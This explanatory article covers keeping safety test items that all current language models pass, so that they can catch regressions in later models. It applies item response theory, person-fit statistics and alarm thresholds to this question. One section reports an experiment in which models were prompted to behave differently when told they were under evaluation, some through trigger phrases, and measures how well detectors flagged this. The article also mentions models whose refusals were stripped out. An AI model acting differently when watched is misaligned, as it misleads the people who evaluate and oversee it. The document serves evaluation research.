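# Keeping safety test items that every current model passes, to catch regressions in later models

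## What a ceiling item is and why test selection discards it

Developers and outside testers check the safety of language models largely with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts with a rule for judging each response. Many of the prompts ask for things no assistant should help with, and some are as plainly harmful as a request for help in abusing a child. Current models almost always refuse such plainly harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report released with them, gives results for single-message child-safety requests in several languages. Three earlier models (Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 and Mythos 5) gave no harmful help. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.95% and Fable 5.1 scored 99.90%, both with a margin of error that reaches 100%.

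A test item that every current model passes doesn't change how the models rank, and it costs money to run. Statistical methods for shortening benchmarks drop such items for that reason. But those methods work from the responses of existing models. A later model could fail the item, so it may still be worth running in safety tests.

### Items, graders and what counts as a pass

An item is a single test prompt together with its criterion for passing. The grader applies the criterion, and can be a rule, a classifier, another language model or a person. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks. Among them, AdvBench uses string matching (searching the response for set phrases), HarmBench uses a language model as judge, and Do-Not-Answer uses a classifier. The same response can pass under one grader and fail under another.

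The passing response to a harmful request is usually a refusal. But a response can contain a refusal and still do harm, so Anthropic reports a harmless response rate, which is the share of harmful requests where the model's response did not facilitate the harm. In one of Anthropic's test scenarios, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades conservatively, and its grader flagged many such responses for their procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use.

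Over-refusal is the opposite fault, refusing a harmless request. It matters because a model that refused everything would pass every harmful-request item. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide to building tests, recommends covering both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not. Harmless requests that every model answers are as easy to find as harmful ones that every model refuses.

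A ceiling item is one that every model in the group studied passes, or very nearly every model. Whether an item qualifies therefore depends on which models are in the group. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from 192 models, ranging from about a billion parameters to about a trillion, and each of AdvBench's 520 harmful requests had at least one response graded as failing. Many of the same requests might have none if the group were a handful of the newest commercial models.

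A regression occurs when a later or modified model loses a behaviour that earlier models showed reliably. A sentinel item is a ceiling item that testers keep and rerun on each new model to detect regressions.

### The two-parameter model

The usual statistical case for dropping ceiling items comes from item response theory, which psychologists and examination boards developed for human tests. Livingston, in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*, describes it as a theory about the probability that a test taker will answer an item correctly. To apply it to safety, researchers treat the language model as the test taker, the prompt as the item and the safe response as the correct answer. The version that the safety studies use has two parameters for each item:

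P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that the model passes the item, and exp is the exponential function. The model's ability, θ (theta), here means how safely it behaves on whatever the benchmark measures. The ability scale has no natural zero, so analysts conventionally put the average model near 0, with most others within a few units of it. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability level at which a model passes half the time. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of passing rises as ability moves past b. When the items are harmful requests, an easy item is one that even a rather unsafe model refuses.

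From P follows the item information, which measures how much one response to the item narrows the estimate of a model's ability, at a given ability level:

I = a²P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half and shrinks towards zero as P approaches zero or one. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information.

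For a healthy model at θ = 1, a ceiling item with a = 1.5 and b = −5 gives a(θ − b) = 1.5 × 6 = 9, so P is 0.9999 and the information is about 0.0003. The same model would have a 50% chance of passing an item of medium difficulty with the same discrimination and b = 1. That item would carry information of 0.56, about 2,000 times as much. A hundred ceiling items would measure the model's ability with a standard error of about 6 units, which is too large to be useful when most models lie within a few units of zero. A hundred medium items would reduce the error to 0.13. Anyone choosing items to place healthy models on the scale will therefore keep the medium items and discard the ceiling items.

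Now suppose that damage has lowered the model's ability to θ = −4. For the ceiling item, a(θ − b) is then 1.5, P is 0.82 and the information is about 0.34, roughly 1,200 times what it was.

| | Healthy model (θ = 1) | Damaged model (θ = −4) |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling item (b = −5), chance of passing | 0.9999 | 0.82 |
| Ceiling item, information | 0.0003 | 0.34 |
| Middling item (b = 1), chance of passing | 0.50 | 0.0006 |
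| Middling item, information | 0.56 | 0.001 |

The item is the same in both columns, but its value depends on who takes it. For human examinees, the primer *Item Response Theory An Introduction* treats difficulty as a location on the ability scale, where easy items distinguish among people of low ability.

A single failure would also be strong evidence of damage. The damaged model fails the ceiling item 18% of the time and the healthy one about once in 8,000 tries, so the damaged model is nearly 1,500 times as likely to fail. A pass is very weak evidence that a model is healthy, because the damaged model still passes about four times in five. A tester would therefore need a fair number of such items, or repeated runs, to detect the damage reliably.

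The table also supports an objection to keeping ceiling items. The damaged model's chance of passing a middling item drops from one half to less than one in a thousand, so a short test made entirely of middling items would expose the damage. If all safe behaviour rose and fell together along one scale, ceiling items would add little to such a test. They would mainly help to show how far the model had fallen, since scores on middling items approach zero early in a decline.

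Safety may not be a single trait, however. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the limits of its own analysis, since a model can resist direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to instructions that an attacker has hidden in its input. Suppose a new release stopped refusing one narrow class of request and behaved normally everywhere else. Its estimated ability would barely change. Only items about that class of request would show the loss, and if every earlier model had passed them, selection would have discarded them. The case for sentinel items rests mostly on narrow regressions of this kind.

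### Why a perfect record gives no difficulty estimate

The value b = −5 in the example is an assumption and could not have been estimated from today's data. Item parameters are usually estimated by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed responses most probable. Suppose 77 models, all at θ = 1, pass an item whose discrimination is 1.5. The probability that all 77 pass is about 2% if b = −1, 83% if b = −3, 99.1% if b = −5, and 99.95% if b = −7. Lowering b always improves the fit, so there is no best value. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that the estimated difficulty of an item that is too easy for the group tends to infinity (negative infinity, in this case).

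Software will still give a finite difficulty if the analyst adds a prior, a starting assumption about which values are plausible. Spagliardi and colleagues use a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For the 77 imaginary models, with their abilities and the item's discrimination held fixed, that prior gives a most probable difficulty of about −1.8. Widening the standard deviation to 3 moves the estimate to −2.9 with the same responses, so the estimate depends far more on the prior than on what the models did.

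A perfect record is compatible with both b = −5 and b = −10. At b = −10, the damaged model in the example would pass with probability 0.9999, the same as the healthy model at b = −5, so the item would almost never detect that amount of damage. To find out where models start to fail an item, researchers have to run it on models that do fail it, such as older models, weaker models, or models they have deliberately damaged.

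### Ranking models and checking for a behaviour

A benchmark can be used to rank models or to check that a required behaviour is present. Item selection has mostly developed around ranking. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items on which all their models scored alike because such items hold "no information about differences within the model cohort", and Spagliardi and colleagues also discard items on which the models hardly vary. This is correct for ranking, because adding the same point to every model's score doesn't change their order.

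Items that nearly everyone passes don't help with ranking, but they are useful for catching the rare failure. A driving examiner checks that each candidate stops at a red light, although nearly all of them do, to keep the rare one who doesn't off the road. Anthropic makes the same distinction for tests of AI agents. Capability evaluations, or "evals", should start with a low pass rate, so that there is room to improve. Regression evals check whether the agent still handles all the tasks it used to, and should have a pass rate of nearly 100%. Anthropic suggests that once an agent passes a capability eval almost every time, the eval can "graduate" into the regression suite, which the team runs continuously.

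Selecting items for how well they rank models can also damage a test's content validity, the degree to which its items cover everything the test claims to measure. Suppose a benchmark covers ten kinds of harm, and every model in the calibration cohort (the models whose responses were used to estimate the parameters) refuses every request in one of them. Dropping that category doesn't change the ranking. Shortened tests are usually judged by whether they reproduce the full test's ranking, so this one would look like an excellent substitute even though it no longer covers one of the ten kinds of harm.

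Researchers who build the short tests acknowledge this limit. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that item parameters depend on the models tested and are not intrinsic to the items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues add that reproducing a full benchmark with fewer items does not show that the same items will stay informative for future models. These warnings don't settle whether the discarded items belong in a separate regression suite, which depends on how a behaviour that every current model shows might fail in later models.

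### Four ways a universal behaviour might break

A model's refusals can weaken as a side effect when a developer or customer trains the finished model on new material, even for a purpose unconnected with safety. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues name this kind of fine-tuning among the changes that short, frequent tests could catch, along with quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory.

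A careless new release could do the same damage on a larger scale, because a new model does not automatically keep every behavior of the last one. Scores can fall even when a developer tests heavily. Across 16 policy areas, with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds), Fable 5.1 had a harmless response rate of 94.67%, against 97.09% for the older Mythos 5. Anthropic measured and published that decline, but a developer with fewer tests might have released the model without noticing it. Models can also change without any announcement. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one hosted model's responses differed from those it gave two months earlier on 33.6% of the items in a truthfulness benchmark, compared with 2.0% for ordinary run-to-run variation.

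When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune, merge, compress or edit them and release the result as a derivative model. The derivative may lose the original's refusals by accident, or removing them may be the whole purpose of the modification. The original developer's test results don't reliably show how the derivative behaves, and whoever made it may have run no safety tests.

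The last way requires no change to the weights. A model used as an agent works inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions and a task environment, and Anthropic notes that testing an agent tests the harness and the model together. A refusal that a model learned mainly in conversation may not carry over when the request arrives as a task to complete with tools. The setting matters even without tools. Fable 5.1's 99.90% on child safety was for single messages. In longer conversations, where a simulated user steered step by step towards a harmful outcome, Anthropic judged its conduct appropriate throughout in 84% of cases, under a different grading rubric. A model could therefore keep passing a sentinel item made of one chat message but carry out the same request inside a harness.

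## Theory and item-response studies of items that no longer separate models

Two research teams shortened safety benchmarks in 2026 by first removing the items on which all their models agreed, then keeping only the most informative of the remaining items. The first stage removed few items, and the second removed almost all of the rest.

### How much each stage removes

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (August 2026) began with 5,255 items from eight benchmarks. They removed 188 items (3.6%) that were unanswered or on which every model got the same grade, leaving 5,067. Items that every model passed make up at most 3.6% of the original set, because the 188 also include the unanswered items and any that every model failed.

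The team then built three fixed tests of 25 items each, to measure what it called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. These 75 items left out 98.5% of the items that remained after the first stage. Adaptive tests, which choose each item based on the model's responses so far, needed only about ten items to estimate a model's score on several of the benchmarks.

In a June 2026 study, Spagliardi and colleagues used six benchmarks with between 29 and 82 models each and discarded every item whose response variance was 0.01 or less. If a share p of the models pass an item, the variance is p(1 − p). With 77 models, a single failure gives 76/77 × 1/77, or 0.013, which is above the cut-off. The same holds for their other cohorts, so the rule removed only items that every model passed or every model failed. With 99 or more models, it would also remove items that exactly one model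 failed, and with them the evidence that a model can fail those items.

Here too, the second stage caused the larger loss. The short tests left out between 80% and 99.9% of the items on the benchmarks where they could reproduce the full ranking well. The 99.9% figure is from AIR-Bench 2024, where an adaptive test used six items in place of 5,694. AIR-Bench sorts its prompts into 314 risk categories, and six items can cover at most six of them. A model that had stopped refusing requests in one of the other 308 categories could get the same result as before.

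Other selection methods treat unanimous items the same way. Spagliardi and colleagues also tried a version of DISCO, which doesn't use item response theory and ranks items by how evenly the models split on them, using the entropy −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). The entropy is zero when every model passes, so unanimous items rank last.

Carefully selected items don't always work better than random samples. On SafetyBench, a random sample of about 556 items reproduced the full ranking well, while the adaptive method fell short even with 3,000. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that by 50 items, random samples predicted the full score at least as well as adaptive tests on five of eight benchmarks. A random sample keeps easy items in proportion to their share of the benchmark. A tester who can run 50 items per benchmark can therefore often get an accurate score without systematically removing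 the easy ones.

### How the teams judged the short tests

Both teams held out some models, chose items using the rest, and checked how well the short test reproduced the full benchmark's results for the held-out models. Spagliardi and colleagues held out ten models at random, compared how the short test and the full benchmark ranked them, and averaged over 70 to 100 such splits. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues held out a quarter of their models in each of 20 splits and mainly measured the error in predicting the full score.

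This procedure guards against choosing items that work only for the models used to choose them. But the held-out models come from the same collection, so the procedure can't test whether the items detect a kind of failure that no model in the collection shows.

Suppose two short tests are identical except that one has a sentinel item where the other has an item of medium difficulty. The sentinel item adds the same point to every held-out model's score, so the test that includes it will look slightly worse. Its benefit could appear only if a model outside the collection failed it. The high correlations in both studies are good evidence that short tests rank existing models accurately, but no evidence about whether the tests would catch a regression. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues accept this limit in their caution about future models. A better trial for regression testing would select items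 using older models, then score the short test on later releases or on models that researchers had deliberately damaged.

Spagliardi and colleagues tried one method that protects some easy items. It sorts items into four bands of difficulty and picks from each band in turn. On AIR-Bench, using the bands slightly lowered the correlation with the full ranking, from 0.88 to 0.84 in a six-item test and from 0.95 to 0.94 in a 38-item test. So keeping a range of difficulty needn't make the ranking much less accurate. However, the method can't restore the unanimous items, because the variance rule has already removed them.

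Fonseca Rivera and colleagues provide some evidence that safe behaviour does not all rise and fall together. If it did, a test of middling items would expose damage, as the previous section explained. Across the eight benchmarks, a single underlying factor explained 47% of the variance between models, and three explained 77%. AdvBench and HarmBench both test whether models refuse harmful requests, yet they fell under different factors. AdvBench was grouped with Health-ORSC, a test of borderline health requests. Those two are the only benchmarks of the eight graded by string matching, so the grouping may partly reflect the grading method.

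Factor analysis works from differences between models, and there are none on ceiling items. If every model refuses all requests of some kind, the analysis can't reveal whether that refusal could fail independently of other refusals.

### Which models are in the cohort

A single permissive model can stop an item from being unanimous, so the results depend heavily on which models are tested. Most of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested are developers' standard releases, and seven developers account for 122 of them. The roster also includes five Hermes models from the company Nous Research and a few fine-tunes by hobbyists, such as MythoMax, Lunaris and Rocinante, made mainly for storytelling and role-play. None of these has a label such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", the usual term for a model whose refusals someone has removed by editing its weights. Some may still be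 permissive, but the roster has no information on this.

Spagliardi and colleagues took the responses for four of their benchmarks from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, and ran 29 models themselves on the other two. They don't name the models.

Another unusual model among the 192 is Llama Guard 4, which Meta built to label messages as safe or unsafe, not to hold conversations. If it answers a harmful request with the single word "unsafe", AdvBench's string matching finds none of its listed refusal phrases and counts a failure. One such model could account for the earlier finding that none of AdvBench's 520 requests was unanimous. Some of those requests may well be ceiling items for every conversational model.

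Removing models from the sample can leave an item unable to separate those that remain. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues limited one analysis to the 134 models with complete scores, the number of items on which scores varied fell from 5,067 to 5,055. The text of the other 12 items hadn't changed, but the remaining models all scored the same on them.

Now suppose that 77 models all refuse a particular request, and researchers add three fine-tunes that comply with every request. The share passing is then 77 out of 80 and the variance is 0.036, so the item survives the first stage. Its difficulty must lie between the two groups, but the data don't determine exactly where.

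The selection rule determines whether the item survives the second stage. In an example using the two-parameter model, the item has a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of −2.5, the 77 ordinary models have an ability of 1, and the three unrestricted models have an ability of −4. The competing item has the same discrimination and a difficulty of 1. Spagliardi and colleagues tested two rules that would treat these items very differently.

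| Rule | Easy item | Middling item | Rule prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total information, summed over all 80 models | 1.5 | 43 | Middling item |
| Lowest total standard error, when the test already has one middling item | 108 | 133 | Easy item |

The total-information rule favours the middling item because nearly all the models are near its difficulty. The standard-error rule adds whichever item most reduces the combined uncertainty about all the models, so after one middling item it would add the easy one. The middling item is so hard for the three unrestricted models that it gives almost no information about them, leaving each with a standard error of about 28. Adding the easy item reduces this to about 2.3, a larger gain than a second middling item would bring across the other 77 models.

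Item response theory doesn't by itself require testers to discard items that every model passes. These items are dropped because the tested group has no models at the unsafe end of the scale. Adding a few unrestricted models could keep them in the test, given a suitable selection rule. But models that comply with everything would show only that an item can be failed. To learn which items would catch a narrow regression, researchers would need models that had lost one kind of refusal and kept the rest.

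### How stable item parameters are

Item parameters depend on the cohort, as Spagliardi and colleagues warn, but other studies disagree about how much this matters in practice.

The strongest evidence that estimates of item difficulty are stable comes from *RIDE* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning. It estimated the difficulty of 2,000 items from the responses of 35 models, then re-estimated it after adding five more models. The two difficulty rankings were nearly identical, with a rank correlation that rounds to 1.00. But the added models were similar to the original ones, and the two classed as weaker had only scored below the original group's average of 68%, so adding them shouldn't be expected to change the estimates much. The correlation would also barely change if a few of the 2,000 items went from being passed by every model to being failed by an added one.

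Discrimination seems less stable than difficulty. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their cohort into two halves, fitted the response model to each, and took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, because many had looked good partly by chance. Adding priors raised the figures to 68% and 76%.

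*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports a similar weakness when the language changes. The study chose items using parameters estimated in one language and tested how well those items ranked models in another. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the correlation for models outside the calibration set was 0.877 when all items shared the same discrimination and 0.777 when each item had its own. Choosing items by difficulty alone also worked better than choosing them by difficulty and discrimination together. Changing the language is different from changing the models, but the result is a reason to distrust finely tuned discrimination values in both cases.

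A unanimous pass record may be weaker evidence when many of the models are closely related. The 1,000 models in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) included only 869 distinct sets of weights, from 50 combinations of model family and size. The paper treats this redundancy as harmless for estimating item parameters from so many models, but warns that it inflates anything counted over models. The number of models that passed a safety item is such a count. If 36 of the models come from one developer, as in the cohort of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, their passes may reflect a single approach to safety training. A later change in that approach could affect all that developer's new models at once.

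Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) raise a more general doubt in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, because benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which statisticians designed the standard estimation methods. A school exam may have thousands of candidates and a few dozen questions, whereas a safety benchmark may have thousands of prompts and fewer than a hundred models. Having so few models most affects the estimates for items that nearly every model passes, since those estimates depend on the few models that fail.

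### Person-fit: when a model fails the easy items

Easy items also have a use in the statistics of human testing. A person-fit statistic measures how plausible a test taker's pattern of right and wrong answers is, given their estimated ability. Someone who answers hard questions correctly but misses easy ones has an unlikely pattern, even if their total score is ordinary. Examiners treat such a pattern as a possible sign of cheating or carelessness.

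When all the items on a test have equal discrimination, two models that pass the same number of items get the same ability estimate, and so the same predicted chance of passing each item. For example, if models A and B each pass four items on a test of six harmful requests, they get the same estimate.

| Item | Predicted chance of passing | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 0.98 | pass | fail |
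| 2 | 0.95 | pass | fail |
| 3 | 0.90 | pass | pass |
| 4 | 0.60 | pass | pass |
| 5 | 0.40 | fail | pass |
| 6 (hardest) | 0.17 | fail | pass |

The probability of a whole pattern is the product of the chance of a pass for each item passed and the chance of a failure for each item failed. This probability is 0.25 for model A and 0.00004 for model B, about 6,800 times smaller. The two models have the same ability estimate and so count as equally safe, even though model B failed the two requests that almost any model should refuse.

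Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a standardised version of this calculation, called l_z:

l_z = (l − E) / √V

Here l is the logarithm of the pattern's probability, and E and V are the average and variance of l for models that behave as the response model predicts. An l_z well below zero means that the pattern is surprisingly unlikely. In the example, l_z is about 0.8 for model A and about −6.2 for model B.

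If a tester drops the two easiest items to save money, model A passes two of the remaining four and model B passes all four. Model B now looks safer, and its pattern of responses looks normal because the person-fit statistic can't detect the problem without the easy items.

True ceiling items could give an even stronger signal. Failing an item that a model had a 99.9% chance of passing lowers l by 6.9, while passing one that it had a 10% chance of passing lowers l by only 2.3. But the size of the drop depends on the item's estimated difficulty, which for a unanimous item comes mostly from the prior. In the previous section's example, a healthy model's failure would lower l by 9 if the item's difficulty were −5, but by only 4.2 if it were −1.8, the estimate under the narrower prior. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed unanimous items before fitting, so their person-fit tests didn't include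 any.

Those tests concerned sandbagging, here meaning behaving more cautiously during an evaluation than in ordinary use. The team gave models a system prompt saying they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Depending on the run, the instruction applied to every item, only to the harm category where the model was weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The detector used 196 HarmBench items, and the team set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10% of the 171 unmodified models.

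At that threshold it flagged 90% of the runs with added caution in one category and 97% of the runs with a trigger phrase, but only 35% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout. A model that becomes more cautious about everything looks much like a model of higher ability, so its response pattern remains plausible. Comparing the model's new ability estimate with an older one caught 84% of the runs with caution throughout.

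All these models had become more cautious and none had lost a refusal, so the experiment didn't test whether the statistic detects narrow regressions. It might, because a narrow regression creates unexpected failures, which can make a pattern improbable just as the unexpected passes from extra caution can. The team also used prompts to produce the sandbagging, and a model whose training had changed might behave less neatly. The experiment had only 30 or 31 runs of each kind.

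### What human testing suggests about ceiling items

Long before language models existed, educational researchers argued about test items that everyone passes. W. James Popham and T. R. Husek addressed the question in 1969 in *Implications of Criterion-Referenced Measurement*. As the previous section did for models, they distinguished norm-referenced tests, which rank people, from criterion-referenced tests, which check people against a fixed standard. One of their examples was a dog owner who wants to build a fence that will keep the dog in the yard. The owner needs to know how high the dog can jump, regardless of how it compares with other dogs.

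Popham and Husek argued that a criterion-referenced test doesn't need people's scores to vary. An item that fails to separate people may stay if it reflects an important part of the standard. After a successful course, every pupil may pass a question on what the course was meant to teach, and deleting that question would remove the test's central content.

This argument applies well to requirements such as refusing to help with child abuse. Developers want every model to meet the requirement, so a perfect pass rate is the intended result. The argument is a good reason to keep at least some items for each required behaviour, even if they don't help rank models.

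Popham and Husek's argument doesn't justify keeping every ceiling item. They required an item to reflect something important in the standard, and fifty rewordings of the same request may reflect only one such thing. Their argument also concerns what a test should cover, and it includes no estimate of how often a future model will fail or whether a different test would detect the failure first. Schools regularly get new pupils, some of whom will probably fail an item that last year's class all passed. New models are far fewer, and many come from the same developers, so there is much less evidence about how often they fail.

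Personality tests offer a second comparison, because many include an infrequency scale, a set of statements that almost everyone answers the same way. An invented example is "I have never spoken to another person", which nearly all respondents would mark as false. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a widely used clinical questionnaire, has such a scale, called F. Its makers chose answers that fewer than one in ten people in their comparison sample gave. Someone who gives many of these answers may have responded at random, misunderstood the questions or exaggerated their symptoms.

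These items are valuable because almost nobody gives the unusual answer, which is also why statistical selection for a personality trait would discard them. Anyone can misread one statement, so psychologists count unusual answers across the whole scale.

The comparison works best for faults that affect an entire test run, such as a provider serving the wrong model, a harness cutting responses short or a grader breaking. These faults may produce wrong results on many unrelated items at once, so a small mixed set of ceiling items should detect them quickly. The comparison is weaker for a narrow regression. Someone who ticks boxes at random will give odd answers on every topic, but a model that has stopped refusing one kind of request would fail only items on that topic, and testers don't know in advance which topic that will be.

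The F scale also had a cohort problem. Psychiatric patients truthfully give some answers that are rare in the general population, so a high score could reflect real illness instead of careless responding. Psychologists later built another scale from answers that were rare among psychiatric patients as well. Similarly, many role-play fine-tunes may answer a harmful request that every commercial model refuses. Answering it would signal a regression in a new commercial model, but could be normal for a fine-tune that has always behaved that way.

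### Saturated benchmarks and their transcripts

Sometimes nearly every item in a benchmark is a ceiling item. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks in areas such as knowledge, reasoning, coding and factual accuracy. They call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest score observed. Their index compares the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models with the statistical uncertainty in that gap. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high.

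The figure of "nearly half" is rough because it depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate uncertainty. They treat a benchmark of n items as if it had only √n, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating. For a 400-item benchmark whose top five models score between 97% and 99%, the index is about 0.81, which counts as high saturation. With all 400 items in the formula, it would be about 0.02, which counts as low. When they used the full item count on their own data, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories, although their order changed little.

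Safety benchmarks vary just as widely in how many models score near the top. In Spagliardi and colleagues' data, 67 of 77 models scored above 95% on Anthropic Red Team, a collection of human-written adversarial conversations. Only 19 did so on HarmBench, and none of the 82 models tested on AIR-Bench did. Testers will therefore find many more candidate sentinel items in some benchmarks than in others.

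Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers set rules in advance for revising, expanding or retiring a benchmark once the leading models' scores become indistinguishable. They also note that this saturation isn't necessarily bad, since it can mean that models have mastered the task. A saturated safety benchmark could join a regression suite instead of being retired.

A saturated benchmark may also contain information that its scores don't capture. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tried to predict how well models would do on hard tasks from the way they solved easy ones in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. An item counted as saturated if the three strongest models from the previous half-year had all solved it. The study used only newer models' correct solutions to those items, so that every score was perfect and couldn't help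 with the prediction.

The best method for predicting a new model's ability used a language model to compare pairs of transcripts and judge which showed more ability. Its average squared error on the ability scale was 0.26, against 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the older ones. The other methods, such as measuring the length and style of the transcripts, were not reliably better than the baseline. Hiding the models' reasoning made the predictions worse in coding, cybersecurity and science.

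Comparing transcripts might also reveal weakening refusals before a model first fails outright, since a model that refuses firmly and one that refuses but adds some useful detail may both pass. But the October paper covers only capability tasks, and a two-sentence refusal contains much less to compare than a long solution. When the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in early 2025, the method underestimated their mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units because it had been calibrated on the previous generation. A tester who used it to look for weakening refusals would have to recheck it whenever developers changed how they trained their models.

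## How many items and repeated runs it takes to detect a regression

A set of sentinel items can raise a false alarm when a healthy model fails a few items by chance, or miss a regression when a broken model happens to pass. To judge a set, testers need its false-alarm rate and its detection rate, which is the chance of an alarm once the model's true failure rate has risen to a stated level. Both depend on the number of items, the number of failures that triggers the alarm, and how often healthy models fail.

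### What a clean run rules out

Suppose a new model passes all 200 items in a sentinel set. Its true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. If the responses are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes all n items, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when the failure rate p is small. For 200 items the bound is about 1.5%, so a run with no failures is good evidence against a failure rate of 3% but can't distinguish 0.1% from 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 responses with no failures. The bound also assumes that the model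 treats each item as an ordinary request, rather than as a memorised example or a recognised test.

The most common error bar for benchmark scores doesn't work when every item passes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a pass rate s as √(s(1 − s)/n), which is zero for a perfect score. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) criticises this false certainty and shows that the formula also understates uncertainty more generally in small tests. In its simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For 200 passes out of 200, the 95% Wilson interval allows a failure rate of up to 1.9%. Akhtar and colleagues use the same standard-error formula in their saturation index, and they had to add a small constant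 to avoid dividing by zero when scores were almost perfect.

### Choosing the alarm threshold

Models that haven't regressed sometimes fail ceiling items, so an alarm at the first failure may go off too often. The table shows the chance of an alarm for a 200-item set when the threshold is set at different numbers of failures, assuming a model that hasn't regressed fails each item 0.3% of the time.

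| Alarm at | Healthy model (0.3%) | Failure rate 1% | Failure rate 2% | Failure rate 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure | 45% | 87% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 2 failures | 12% | 60% | 91% | 98% |
| 3 failures | 2.3% | 32% | 76% | 94% |
| 4 failures | 0.3% | 14% | 57% | 85% |

With an alarm at four failures, a tester would see a false alarm about once in 300 releases. The tester would detect a rise in the failure rate to 3% most of the time and a rise to 2% slightly more than half the time, but would usually miss a rise to 1%, even though that is more than three times the normal rate.

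The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. If someone only has to read a few transcripts, an alarm at the first failure is acceptable. If an alarm delays a release, a threshold of four failures may be more sensible. Using more items improves both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate. With 1,000 items and an alarm at nine failures, the false-alarm chance is about 0.4%, and the detection chance is 67% at a 1% failure rate and 99.8% at 2%.

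Tests with a few dozen items can detect only large changes. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how fine-tuning changed two open-weight models, partly with 35 harmful requests from HarmBench. With those requests, the smallest drop in refusal rate that could be detected 80% of the time was 11 to 23 percentage points, depending on the comparison. One of the models refused just 87% of the requests before any fine-tuning, so its responses varied more than responses to ceiling items would. Halving the smallest detectable drop takes four times as many items.

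### When only one category breaks

The table assumes that failures are spread evenly over the set, but a narrow regression may affect only one kind of request.

Suppose the 200 items cover 20 categories of harm with ten items each, and a new model fails 25% of the time in one category. The chance that at least one of that category's ten items fails is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. If the set had only one item for the category, the chance would be 25%. The score on the whole set falls only from 99.7% to 98.5%, and an alarm triggered by four or more failures across the set would go off 37% of the time.

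Kaplan found a pattern like this in a preliminary run that covered seven kinds of behaviour. After fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, the model's score for turning down extra resources and powers fell by about 18 points, but its overall score didn't change. The 18-point estimate came from few questions and had a wide margin of error, but the score also fell by 12 points in a repeat with newly written questions.

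Testers can check each category separately, but every extra check adds a chance of a false alarm. If a tester runs 20 checks on a healthy model and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of checks. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the strongest result with that same threshold, the next with 5% divided by 19, and so on until a result misses its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies Holm's method to every comparison it runs, so that users can't correct only for the results they choose to report. It also offers the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags.

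In the 20-category example, the Bonferroni standard is 0.25% per category. A healthy model has a 3% chance of failing at least one of a category's ten items, which is above that standard, and a 0.04% chance of failing two or more, which is below it. An alarm triggered by two failures in the same category would detect the 25% break 76% of the time, twice as often as the rule based on total failures, with a 0.8% chance of a false alarm across the whole set.

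Very fine categories weaken this approach. With the 314 risk categories of AIR-Bench and ten items in each, the standard is so strict that an alarm requires three failures in one category. The chance of detecting the same break drops to 47%, even though the test has 3,140 items.

A follow-up test works better than either fixed rule. After one failure, the tester runs 20 fresh items from the same category and raises the alarm if at least two of them fail. In the 20-category example, this would detect the broken category 92% of the time and raise a false alarm on about 0.1% of releases. For a model that has not regressed, it would require about 12 extra responses per release on average. The tester has to keep fresh items in reserve for every category.

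### Why reruns and rewordings are weaker than new items

New test items take effort to write, so testers may prefer to run the same items several times. Miller shows what this can achieve by splitting the variance of a score into two parts:

variance = (V + W/K) / n

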